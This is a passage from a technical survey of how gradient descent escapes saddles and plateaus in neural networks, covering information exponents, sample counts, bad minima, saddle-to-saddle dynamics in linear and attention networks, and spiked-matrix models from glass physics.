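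The initial overlap also matters more at higher degree. Halving it adds 0.7/c to the escape time at k = 2, but doubles the escape time at k = 3 and quadruples it at k = 4. At k = 3, if m starts below zero, dm/dt = cm² moves it towards zero, where it stops, so under the averaged equation half of all random starts never escape. With an even activation this problem does not arise, because the student can learn either the teacher's vector or its negative.

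### How many examples the escape takes

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) defined the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and proved how many examples one-pass SGD needs. This number grows faster with d than the escape time does, because the noise from single examples requires a smaller learning rate.

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short derivation. The gradient from one example has a component of about m^(k−1) towards the teacher, and a random part with squared length of about d. The random part lengthens the student's vector, and rescaling the vector to length one then shrinks the overlap. With learning rate η, one example changes m on average by

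η m^(k−1) − ½ η² d m

The best learning rate is η = m^(k−2)/d, and the gain is then m^(2k−3)/(2d) per example. At k = 2 the best rate is 1/d whatever the overlap is, but at k = 4 and m = 1/√d it is only 1/d². Adding up the number of examples from m = 1/√d to a fixed overlap gives the following counts:

| Information exponent k | Example target | Examples needed, in order of magnitude | At d = 10,000 |
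|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d log d | 10⁵ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 10¹² |

The theorems of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath match these counts. They proved that for k of at least 3, slightly more than d^(k−1)(log d)² examples are enough and far fewer than d^(k−1) are not, if the learning rate is small enough to control the noise. When the learning rate is only required to be bounded, they could rule out success only below about d^(k/2) examples.

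Once the overlap has reached a fixed size, the number of examples needed to finish grows only in proportion to d, for every k. For k of at least 2, almost all the data therefore goes into the search near m = 0. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, runs on the target z³ − 3z from random starts used 90 million examples and differed widely during the search. Starting from an overlap of 0.5, runs with z² and with z³ − 3z converged within 1.5 million examples and stayed close to the averaged curve. The saddle therefore greatly increases the data needed here, but a run that escapes it still reaches the teacher.

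Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, found the same powers of N in a model without a teacher. A single neuron has to find one of N hidden features in N inputs, using a Hebbian rule, which strengthens weights when input and output are active together. Features with a symmetric distribution give a gradient proportional to m³ and a learning time of order N³/(log N)². Asymmetric features give m² and N²/log N. The symmetric case corresponds to k = 4 and the asymmetric case to k = 3, except that the logarithms here shorten the learning time, because the neuron only has to find the nearest of the N features. Simulations of the asymmetric case, averaged over 100 runs, matched the prediction.

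Brito also counted about 3^N saddles in this model, because each weight can be zero, positive or negative. But the learning time grows only as a power of N, so it depends on how close to the saddles a run starts and how flat they are, and very little on how many there are.

### Lower counts through smoothing or reuse

The d^(k−1) count belongs to plain one-pass SGD, and other methods need fewer examples for the same task. Damian and colleagues replaced the loss at each point by its average over random points at a distance λ around it. This raises the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient as long as the overlap is below λ/√d. The number of examples becomes

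d^(k−1) λ^(−(2k−4)) + d/ε

up to logarithms, where ε is the loss to be reached. The largest smoothing distance that the proof allows is λ = d^(1/4), which reduces the first term to d^(k/2). For 10,000 inputs, this is a million examples instead of 100 million at k = 3, and 100 million instead of 10¹² at k = 4. After the escape, the method switches off the smoothing, and the second term, d/ε, is the cost of the final approach. For k = 1 and k = 2, plain SGD is already close to the best possible count.

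Using each example more than once also helps. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that two steps on the same batch can be enough for gradient descent to find directions that it would otherwise miss because of their information exponent. The first step makes the weights depend on each example's label y, so the second update contains terms in y² as well as y. The square of a label can have a lower information exponent than the label. For example, z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but its square has exponent 2 because it contains a multiple of z² − 1.

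A plateau that is impractically long in one-pass theory may therefore be much shorter in ordinary training, which goes through the data many times. The d^(k−1) counts are best applied to runs that use each example only once.

### Many features of higher degree

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, combined many features with higher degree. Their teacher has many perpendicular features, of which the jth has strength j^(−a) with a above ½, and an even activation with information exponent k above 2. The student's units start with extremely small weights, and each unit's output weight equals the squared length of its input weight vector.

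One-pass SGD with learning rate η learns feature j after about j^a d^(k/2−1)/η steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss has the same two terms as with squared activations, with t replaced by ηt/d^(k/2−1). The power law keeps its slope, but the whole curve shifts to later times.

The individual steps are much sharper than with squared activations. For k = 4, the squared overlap q between a student unit and a feature of strength λ obeys dq/dt = 8λq² while it is small, so

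q(t) = 1 / (1/q(0) − 8λt)

With q(0) = 1/10,000 and λ = 1, this formula blows up at t = 1,250. After 90% of the wait, q is still only 0.001, and after 99% it is 0.01. For a single unit with squared activation and the same start, g would already be 0.28 after 90% of the wait. The overlaps therefore give little warning of an escape at k = 4.

The wait before a student unit learns a feature is proportional to 1/(λq(0)), where λ is the feature's strength and q(0) is their initial squared overlap, so doubling either one halves the wait. For example, a unit will learn the weaker of two features first if that feature is half as strong but has three times the initial squared overlap with the unit. Ren and colleagues proved that, for k = 4, pairs of units and features are learned in decreasing order of λq(0), with each unit used once.

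Once a unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the error and the remaining units no longer move towards it. A student network therefore needs only slightly more units than features, about P log P for P features. The proof requires P to be at most a small power of d, and the number of examples is d^(k−1) times a power of P.

With a fixed number of examples n, the best learning rate is the one suited to the weakest feature the run can still learn. This rate has to shrink in proportion to that feature's strength, so learning feature j takes about j^(2a) examples instead of j^a. At a = 1, the transient falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

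The two terms of the loss also suggest how to divide a computing budget between width and training steps. Computation is proportional to width times steps, and a run uses its budget best when the transient and the width floor are about equal. At a = 1 and a fixed learning rate, width and steps should then both grow as the square root of the budget. Simulations of gradient descent on the expected loss with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 features and a = 0.8 gave roughly the predicted slope.

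### When saddles are the only obstacle

In all these examples, the student eventually reaches the best loss that its width allows, unless it gets stuck at m = 0. That outcome depends on the match between student, teacher and data. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath describe a student whose activation differs from the teacher's, so that the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. The student leaves the saddle at m = 0 on the usual d log d scale, but then settles at m = 0.71. With the sign of the m² term reversed, the random start lies next to a local minimum, and SGD makes no progress in any number of steps polynomial in d.

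Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, studied the stationary points more generally. Their network computes Σ b_i (v_i·x)^D, where training changes both the output weights b_i and the weight vectors v_i. Every such network is a polynomial of degree D in the inputs, and its width falls into one of three regimes:

- Narrow networks can represent only a thin subset of these polynomials, with no volume.
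- At intermediate widths, the subset has volume but still leaves some polynomials out.
- Wide networks can represent all of them.

For D = 2, both boundaries lie at width d, so there is no intermediate regime. For D of at least 3, the intermediate regime begins at a width equal to the number of coefficients divided by d, rounded up, with four small exceptions. The wide regime begins at no more than twice that width. With 100 inputs, the first boundary is at 100 units for D = 2, 1,717 for D = 3 and 44,213 for D = 4.

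Arjevani and colleagues proved that, for a network with squared activations and at least d units, every starting point has a path to the global minimum along which the loss never rises. This holds for any smooth convex loss on the output polynomial. But gradient descent does not necessarily follow that path, because parts of it may be flat.

For narrower networks with squared activations and Gaussian data, they list every stationary point. They assume the teacher is a symmetric matrix with d distinct non-zero eigenvalues. A student of rank w has exactly one stationary point for each choice of w of the teacher's d eigenvectors. At that point, the student's eigenvalues are the chosen ones, each increased by 1/(w + 2) times the sum of the unchosen ones. The plateau calculated earlier for squared activations is a limiting case, in which the student uses only directions that the teacher does not.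 The teacher's eigenvalues add up to 1 in that calculation, so each of the student's is 1/(w + 2).

The list also gives the number of descending directions at each point. If all the teacher's eigenvalues are positive, this number equals the number of pairs in which an unchosen eigenvalue is larger than a chosen one. Only the choice of the w largest eigenvalues has no such pair, so it is the only minimum, and all the other points are strict saddles. If the student's output weights are fixed and positive, students of lower rank do not add any bad minima either, because an unused unit can grow in any direction that lowers the loss.

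*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a wider network with an activation of degree four. The target is an unknown even polynomial of degree four along one direction. The loss has bad saddles, but gradient flow with weight vectors of fixed length avoids them and reaches a low error in time of order log d, on a fixed set of about d^3.1 examples. The proof requires the target to have a degree-two part, which makes the overlap grow exponentially early in training.

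### Minima that more training does not escape

The conclusion changes if the teacher's eigenvalues have different signs. Suppose the target is 3x₁² − 2x₂² with two Gaussian inputs, and the student has one unit, b(v·x)². The loss has two stationary points with nonzero output, one for each eigenvector, and both are local minima. A student with positive b ends at (7/3)x₁², with a mean squared error of 10.7. A student with negative b ends at −x₂², with an error of 24, compared with 27 for a student that always outputs zero.

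A student cannot always switch from one sign to the other. Under gradient flow, b² − |v|²/D stays constant for every unit, just as u² − v² does in the two-weight example. If b² starts larger than |v|²/D, b can never reach zero, so its sign never changes.

Arjevani and colleagues used this to show that bad minima also exist in arbitrarily wide networks. If D is even, the target is negative for every non-zero input, and every unit starts with a positive b whose sign cannot change, then the student's output never falls below zero during training. Gradient flow either diverges or converges to a point that is not a global minimum, although the network could represent the target exactly.

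These starts fill a region with positive volume, so a random start has a positive probability of lying in it. The theorem that gradient descent almost surely avoids strict saddles does not rule out this failure, because it allows convergence to bad local minima. Saddles delay training without changing the result if, in addition, no bad minimum attracts a set of starts with positive volume. That condition fails in this example, and training longer does not help a run that starts in this region.

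The plateau at such a minimum can also look like a plateau at a saddle. When D = 4 and all the weight vectors have shrunk to zero, the loss changes only at fourth order in v, so every Hessian eigenvalue is zero, as at a higher-order saddle. Restarting with different signs of b is a better way to tell the two apart than waiting.

Extra width makes the problem less likely if the signs of the output weights are random. With w units, the probability that every sign starts wrong is 2^(−w), which is 50% for one unit and 0.1% for ten. Targets with features of both signs are harder, because the student needs enough units of each sign. Suppose a teacher with squared activations has three positive and three negative features, and the student's signs are random and fixed. A student with six units has only a 31% chance of having three of each, and all other starts end with an error above zero. With twelve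 units, the chance of having at least three of each is 96%. In this case, width changes the final error as well as the length of the plateau.

The number of stationary points also depends on the input distribution. For inputs with independent coordinates, the loss of a network with squared activations contains an extra term that vanishes when the fourth moment is three times the squared variance, as for Gaussian inputs. Arjevani and colleagues proved that for some other distributions, and for a set of teachers with positive volume, the loss for fitting a single unit has (3^d − 1)/2 stationary points instead of d. With ten inputs, that is 29,524 instead of 10. This matches Brito's count if v and −v are treated as one. The theorem does not determine how many of these points are minima, but it shows that we may learn little about real data from a complete list of stationary points for Gaussian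 data.

ReLU networks can also have bad minima. In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field examined students trained on Gaussian data, with the number of student units, teacher units and input dimensions all equal to d. They found several families of local minima that are not global. As d grows, the loss shrinks as 1/d in some families and approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 in others. In their experiments, a standard random initialisation favoured the families whose loss shrinks.

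Whether a stationary point is a saddle or a minimum can depend on the size of the network. One of these families consists of saddles when d is small and minima when d is large, and according to the formulas, the change happens at d ≈ 5.71. Arjevani and Field also found that adding student units can turn such minima into saddles, though they left a rigorous proof to later work. When d is large, the Hessian eigenvalues at the bad minima are almost the same as those at the global minimum, so the clearest sign of a bad minimum is its higher loss.

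## Deep networks with small initial weights

The gradient for one layer of a deep network contains the product of all the other layers' weights. If every weight starts small, the gradients are even smaller, so training is slow at first near the origin, where all weights are zero. The three-weight example shows this delay in its simplest form. In a full network, the delay can recur several times, once for each part of the task the network learns.

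### The order of the saddle at the origin

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, so its output is Mx with M = W_L⋯W_1. Let C be the average of yxᵀ over the data, the matrix of correlations between labels y and inputs x. For uncorrelated inputs of variance one and half the squared error, the loss is, up to a constant,

½‖C‖² − ⟨C, M⟩ + ½‖M‖²

where ⟨C, M⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since M is a product of L matrices, the middle term has degree L in the weights and the last term has degree 2L. At the origin the first L−1 derivatives therefore vanish, and the first non-zero one is of order L.

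The origin is a saddle point, not a minimum, because changing the sign of one weight matrix changes the sign of ⟨C, M⟩, so for every direction in which this term raises the loss, there is another in which it lowers it. The saddle is strict with two layers and higher-order with three or more, and each further layer makes it flatter.

The distance from a random starting point to the nearest saddle depends on the network's width. Jacot and colleagues considered hidden layers of width w and independent Gaussian weights with variance w^(−γ). If γ is above 1, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2), while the distance to the nearest global minimum stays of order one. If γ is at least 1 − 1/L but below 1, the starting point is close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. At γ = 1, both distances are of order one.

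In a network with three or more layers, setting only the first and last weight matrices to zero makes every gradient vanish, so there is usually a saddle closer than the origin. Those two matrices have a number of entries proportional to w, each of size about w^(−γ/2), which gives the distance in the theorem.

In simulations of four-layer linear networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, increasing the width made the plateaus disappear when γ was below 1, left their length roughly unchanged when γ was 1, and made them longer when γ was above 1. If a wider network stays on a plateau longer, it is therefore worth checking the variance of its initial weights as well as its learning rate.

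### The learning time of one direction

The singular value decomposition of C is a sum of terms s·pqᵀ. Each pairs an input direction q with an output direction p, and the singular value s is the strength of the correlation between them. If the weights start aligned with these directions, each singular value has its own independent chain of weights, as in the exact solution of Saxe and colleagues.

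With two layers, the chain is the pair with loss ½(s − uv)². If both weights start at ε, the product a = uv follows the logistic equation of the two-weight example, with s in place of 1:

da/dt = 2a(s − a),  so  a(t) = s / (1 + (s/ε² − 1) e^(−2st))

and reaches half its target at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/ε² − 1) ≈ (1/s) ln(√s/ε)

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value s. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, regardless of ε.

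If a task has two directions of strength 1 and 0.5 and all the weights start at ε = 0.001, the learning times are 6.9 and 13.1, respectively. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 690 and 1,310 steps.

| Time t | Product for s = 1 | Product for s = 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.622 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.985 | 0.008 | 0.121 |
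| 13.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.496 | 0.00001 |

The loss has one plateau near 0.625 and another near 0.125, the error that remains when the network has learned only the stronger direction. With ε = 0.1, the learning times are 2.3 and 3.9. The network starts learning the second direction before it has finished learning the first, so the loss falls without a clear second plateau. The two drops in loss are separate only when the starting weights are small enough.

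A third layer separates the learning of the two directions much more sharply. Each weight then grows as dw/dt ≈ sw², and the learning times at ε = 0.001 are about 1,000 for the stronger direction and 2,000 for the weaker one. By the time the stronger direction is half learned, the weights for the weaker one have only doubled, from 0.001 to 0.002. In a two-layer network, they have grown to 0.032 by the corresponding point.

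If training of a two-layer network stops at time T, the network will not have learned the directions with strength s below roughly ln(1/ε)/T. For ε = 0.001 and T = 10, that threshold is about 0.7.

### From saddle to saddle

The second plateau in this example is also a saddle. The first pair of weights has reached its target, the second pair is still almost zero, and the curvature along the second pair is −0.5. A network with a single hidden unit would stop at the same solution. Training thus moves from one saddle to the next, and at each saddle the network computes something a smaller network could compute. Each transition raises the rank of M by one or, in other architectures, adds one unit. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

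The waits overlap because the weaker direction grows from the first step. It takes 13.1 time units to learn, but only 6.2 of those come after the stronger direction has been learned.

All this assumes that the initial weights are aligned with the data. For random Gaussian initial weights, Jacot and colleagues proved how the first transition happens in the limit where the size of those weights goes to zero, assuming that the largest singular value of C is unique. After the wait at the origin, the network moves exactly as a network with one unit per layer would, up to a rotation of the hidden units, and approaches a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one.

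The result holds with probability one for up to three layers, and with probability at least one half for deeper networks. By symmetry, half of all small random starts have a positive ⟨C, M⟩ and therefore a loss just below that of the origin. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so from these starts it cannot converge to the origin or to any other saddle with the same loss. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the probability is one at every depth.

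Everything after the first transition is also a conjecture in their paper. A Gaussian start makes unlucky directions at the origin improbable, but training may not reach the next saddle from an equally typical direction, which is one obstacle to a proof. Adding a little random noise near the saddle would remove this obstacle.

The other obstacle arises in networks with more than two layers. At the origin, the loss changes at order L in every direction. At the rank-one saddle, it curves upwards in some directions and is very flat in others, so the proof for the origin does not apply there. In a simulation, a four-layer network of width 100 was trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, and its loss curve had the three plateaus the conjecture predicts.

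Proofs for other architectures also focus on the first transition. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Weights that start at size δ stay of order δ for a time of order δ^(−(L−2)), while their direction settles at a stationary point of the correlation between the network's output and the labels.

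Kumar and Haupt then proved that, under certain conditions, hidden units whose weights are zero before the network escapes the origin keep zero weights until it reaches the next saddle. In their example, a network with 50 squared units learned from a teacher network with two. The weights that were close to zero just before the escape were still close to zero 5,000 iterations later, at the next saddle. The theorem requires smoother gradients than ReLU has, but it covers deep linear networks and squared ReLU units.

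Later saddles behave similarly if training comes close enough to them. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, proved that gradient flow started near a saddle with unused units stays there for a long time, while the small weights converge in direction. They did not prove that training from the origin gets close enough to such a saddle for the theorem to apply. Proofs of the entire sequence of saddles exist for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but not for deep networks in general.

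### Directions before strengths

For two-layer linear networks, the entire sequence is proved. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, start the output layer at zero and the input layer at random orthogonal vectors of squared length 2ρ. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. As ρ goes to zero, the network learns a direction of singular value σ at the time

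t = ln(1/ρ) / (2σ)

Here ρ corresponds to ε², so ρ = 10⁻⁶ gives times of 6.9 for σ = 1 and 13.8 for σ = 0.5, close to the exact times in the example. Between these times the network computes the sum of the strongest terms of C, and Martin and colleagues confirm that each such point is a strict saddle. They credit the stepwise result to earlier work. They themselves describe how random weights align with the data and what happens when the number of directions becomes very large.

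Alignment takes place while the loss is still flat. As long as the weights are small, their component along a direction of strength σ grows as e^(σt), so the strongest directions soon dominate. The squared error in the orientation of the k leading directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(σ_k − σ_(k+1))t), up to a constant factor. This rate does not depend on ρ. For singular values of 1 and 0.5, the exponential is e^(−t), which is 0.7% at t = 5. By then the loss in the example above is still 0.60, against 0.625 at the start. As in the soft committee machine, most of the progress towards the next step can happen while the loss is flat.

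Classification accuracy can also change before the loss does, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) finds that a linear network with three or more layers can recover the correct classifier while its outputs are still tiny. The rank-one escape that Jacot and colleagues describe comes afterwards and is a bottleneck for classification. Recording accuracy as well as loss is therefore useful during a long first plateau.

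Martin and colleagues also let the input dimension, the width and the number of outputs grow in proportion. The singular values then fill a continuous range, and the separate steps in the loss merge into a smooth decline. At time t, the remaining loss comes from the singular values below ln(1/ρ)/(2t). In networks with squared activations, the steps for features of graded strength merge in the same way.

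The boundary between learned and unlearned directions is sharp only when the initial weights are extremely small. A single direction rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.4/ln(1/ρ) of its waiting time, which is 24% for ρ = 10⁻⁸ and 5% for ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ in one of their simulations to make the boundary visible.

A network with fewer hidden units than C has non-zero singular values learns only the strongest directions, one per hidden unit. Their theorem shows that gradient flow reaches this solution with probability one for any ρ, and no network of the same width can fit C better. Under these assumptions, the saddles delay learning but do not worsen the final fit. The early alignment probably does not require uncorrelated inputs, because the input covariance appears only in terms that are negligible when the weights are small.

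### Convolutional kernels and attention heads

Attention heads and convolutional kernels can join a solution one at a time, as hidden units do. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe all three as units whose contributions add up:

Σ φ(x; u_i) v_i

where u_i are the weights inside unit i and v_i are its output weights. For an attention head, u_i contains the key and query weights, which determine how strongly the head attends to each position.

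Zhang and colleagues proved that every stationary point of a network with H − 1 units gives stationary points of the same network with H units. Fukumizu and Amari had found two ways to build them for ordinary hidden layers, by duplicating a unit or by adding one that contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues extended duplication to every unit of this form, and the second method to units that output zero for every input at some setting of their incoming weights. They also added constructions for two kinds of units. For units such as ReLU, the incoming weights of two copies may differ by a positive factor. For linear units, one unit's weights may be a combination of the others'.

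Under gradient flow, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A network with 50 identical attention heads therefore computes only what a single head could, for as long as gradient flow continues. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays that way if zero incoming weights make its activation zero for every input. Heads in linear self-attention, which omits softmax normalisation, meet this condition. With softmax, a head whose key and query weights are zero still averages its inputs, so its output weights receive a gradient and do not stay at zero.

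Random initial weights satisfy these relations only approximately, so a few directions or units must grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that cause this in two-layer networks, one for linear units and one for units that are quadratic in their incoming weights.

In linear networks, the data determine how much the directions differ in size during training. By the time the strongest direction reaches order one, the second strongest has grown to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. At ε = 0.001, this is 0.03 for singular values of 1 and 0.5. For singular values of 1 and 0.9 it is 0.5, so there is no clear rank-one step.

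In networks with quadratic units, including linear self-attention, units grow at different times because their starting weights differ. If training also changes the output weights, each unit's contribution to the output is a product of three weights, and small weights grow roughly as dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is only at about 0.004. With exponential growth, the second would have been at 0.8.

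The two mechanisms predict different responses to changes in the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on targets with three directions:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Directions of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

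More heads help because some are then likely to start with nearly the same advantage. The plateaus can also appear when training doesn't start near a saddle. In a linear network with large, low-rank initial weights, the loss first dropped exponentially and then reached its plateaus, so a fast start does not rule out later saddles.

The theorems about stationary points and preserved relations cover deep networks and, for duplicated heads, attention with softmax. The theory of the dynamics covers only the early phase of training in two-layer networks, and the argument for later transitions is heuristic. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations and conjecture that the same distinction between linear and quadratic units applies. Two-layer tanh networks are a likely exception. Their small weights become rank one, as in a linear network, but gradient flow does not preserve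 this relation once the activation's curvature matters, so nothing leads the network to a saddle of a one-unit network.

### The escape law for smooth nonlinear networks

For the first plateau of a deep nonlinear network, Rawal and DeWeese proved a formula that depends on the number of layers with small weights. The first r layers start at size ε and the others at ordinary size. The activation σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope there, as for tanh. The input-target correlation is Γ = ‖E[yx]‖, the length of the average of label times input. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

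- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- (1/Γ) log(1/ε) for r = 2,
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more.

If all the layers start small, r equals the depth, and these are the escape times of deep linear networks. But a ten-layer network with only two small layers has a logarithmic escape time, like a two-layer network, and the total depth changes only the constant.

The simplest case is a chain of single weights in which r weights start at ε and the product of the rest stays fixed at κ. Each small weight follows dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1). Integrating up to a threshold ϑ gives (ϑ − ε)/(κΓ) for r = 1, ln(ϑ/ε)/(κΓ) for r = 2 and (ε^(−(r−2)) − ϑ^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)κΓ) for larger r. For κΓ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1, the waits are:

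| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Halving Γ doubles every entry.

### Why the layers grow together

To extend this calculation from a chain to a full network, Rawal and DeWeese show that the small layers stay nearly equal in size throughout the escape. The argument has four steps:

1. In a linear network, enlarging one layer by 1% changes the output exactly as much as enlarging the next layer by 1%. Under gradient flow, the squared norm of a layer changes at −2 times the slope of the loss under such an enlargement. The squared norms of neighbouring layers therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. The conserved quantity u² − v² in the two-weight example is the smallest case.
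2. With an activation σ between the layers, the two enlargements no longer have quite the same effect. They differ by zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to the activation. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which at z = 0.01 is 0.007% of the unit's output. Near the origin, the difference between the squared norms is therefore almost constant.
3. A network with such small activations is almost linear, and the gradient pushes the first layer towards the single vector E[yx]. As this part of the first layer grows, the output correlates more with the target, which strengthens the gradients for all the small layers. They grow at a common size w, with dw/dt proportional to Γw^(r−1). The layers of ordinary size hardly move.
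4. Integrating this equation gives the three escape laws.

Most of the proof consists of showing that the errors in steps 2 and 3 remain small until the network has escaped.

### Tests and use of the escape law

The law leaves one constant unknown for each r. Rawal and DeWeese fitted it at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times for all the larger values, with r from 1 to 6 and 12 random starts. The predictions agreed closely with gradient flow in finite networks. For r = 4, the fitted constant changed by less than 10% for each of three smooth activations (tanh, GELU and SiLU) as ε rose from 0.12 to 0.6 of the escape threshold.

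They also tested the law on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They fitted a constant on a single MNIST condition, and Γ computed from the training set then predicted the other escape times on both datasets, for artificial targets and for targets made from the class labels. Escape times under ordinary gradient descent and minibatch SGD also matched the predictions, although the theorem covers only gradient flow.

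Using the law requires a short calibration run. Suppose r = 4, ϑ = 0.1 and a run with ε = 0.05 escapes after 300 steps. The escape time is proportional to ε⁻² − ϑ⁻², which is 300 for ε = 0.05 and 9,900 for ε = 0.01, so a run with ε = 0.01 needs about 9,900 steps at the same learning rate. One pass through the data gives Γ, but Γ alone is enough to compare tasks only if their other properties are similar.

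Γ is the length of a vector, so different parts of the target can cancel. For two teacher units of equal strength and inputs of equal variance, Γ is proportional to 2 cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the units' weight vectors. The wait is about eight times as long at 170 degrees as at 90 degrees, even though the units are just as strong. Across 18 test conditions, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions from three measures that ignored the angles were off by 38 to 49%.

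The law does not apply when Γ is zero, as it is for phase retrieval and other targets with an information exponent above 1. For these targets, the escape depends on higher-order correlations and happens on a different timescale. The theorem also requires the starting weights to have a positive overlap with the target. Changing the sign of the last layer reverses this overlap, so the condition excludes half of all symmetric random starts.

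The theorem also assumes a single output. E[yx] is then one vector, and all the teacher's units contribute to one joint escape, in proportions that the teacher and the input covariance determine in advance. With several outputs, E[yx] becomes a matrix, and its singular values could produce separate steps, as in a linear network. Rawal and DeWeese leave that case open.

The theorem covers only the escape from the saddle at the origin, and a network can go straight from there to the specialisation plateau. For a teacher with equally strong, perpendicular units and inputs of equal variance, E[yx] points along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which is also the direction of every student unit at the symmetric fixed point of the soft committee machine. The length of this second plateau depends on how much the hidden units differ from one another.

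## Models of slow dynamics from the physics of glasses

A glass is a liquid that cooled too fast to crystallise. Its atoms are disordered, and it keeps moving towards lower energy, ever more slowly, without reaching the crystal. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) explain in *Comparing Dynamics* why physicists compare this process with neural network training. The loss corresponds to the energy, the weights to the positions of the atoms, and the training examples to the fixed random forces between them. Starting gradient descent from random weights corresponds to a quench, a sudden drop from high to low temperature. In a teacher-student problem, the teacher's weights correspond to the crystal.

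The surfaces in these models can have exponentially many saddles and minima, but physicists can often calculate where descent on them ends. A plateau only delays descent in some of the models but traps it permanently in others.

### A hidden direction in a noisy matrix

The simplest model has no bad minima at all. Take a symmetric N × N matrix

M = J + ρ v vᵀ

where J is random noise with entries of variance 1/N, v is a hidden vector of length one, and ρ is the signal strength. The task is to find v by gradient flow on the energy E(x) = −½ xᵀMx, with x confined to a sphere of squared radius N. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, use this model to introduce the subject.

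On the sphere, the gradient vanishes wherever Mx is a multiple of x, so the stationary points are the N eigenvectors of M and their negatives. At the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_α, the curvature in the direction of another eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ_β, is λ_α − λ_β. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore gives two minima, the one with the smallest gives two maxima, and the remaining 2N − 4 points are saddles. The saddles closest in energy to the minima have only one descending direction.

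For large N, the eigenvalues of the noise fill the interval from −2 to 2 with a semicircular density. If ρ is above 1, the signal adds one eigenvalue outside this interval, at ρ + 1/ρ. The cosine between its eigenvector and v is √(1 − 1/ρ²), or 0.75 for ρ = 1.5 and 0.87 for ρ = 2. If ρ is below 1, no eigenvalue separates from the rest, and the top eigenvector is almost perpendicular to v. This change is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, and it appears again below in the spiked matrix-tensor model and in phase retrieval.

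Gradient flow multiplies the component of x along each eigenvector by e^(λ_α t) and rescales x to keep it on the sphere. The energy per dimension is −½ times the average eigenvalue, weighted by the squared components. A random start weights all the eigenvalues about equally, so its energy is close to zero. Later the eigenvalues near 2 dominate. There are few of them, since the semicircle's density falls to zero as √(2 − λ), and the sum of the squared components before rescaling therefore grows as e^(4t)/t^(3/2). Half the slope of its logarithm is the average eigenvalue, 2 − 3/(4t), which gives

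E/N = −1 + 3/(8t)

The energy is −0.963 at t = 10 and −0.996 at t = 100. On a loss curve this looks like a plateau at −1.

The run slows down because the surface curves downwards in fewer and fewer directions. At time t, these are the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue exceeds the current average, and their share of all directions shrinks as t^(−3/2). In 10,000 dimensions without a signal, about 44 of them are left at t = 10 and one or two at t = 100.

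### The search time

With ρ above 1, the energy at the minima is −½(ρ + 1/ρ), which is −1.083 for ρ = 1.5 and −1.25 for ρ = 2. The run leaves the plateau at −1 for this lower value once the component along the top eigenvector outweighs all the others together. A random start puts about 1/N of its squared length on that component. Bonnaire and colleagues estimate the search time as

t* ~ ln N / (ρ + 1/ρ − 2)

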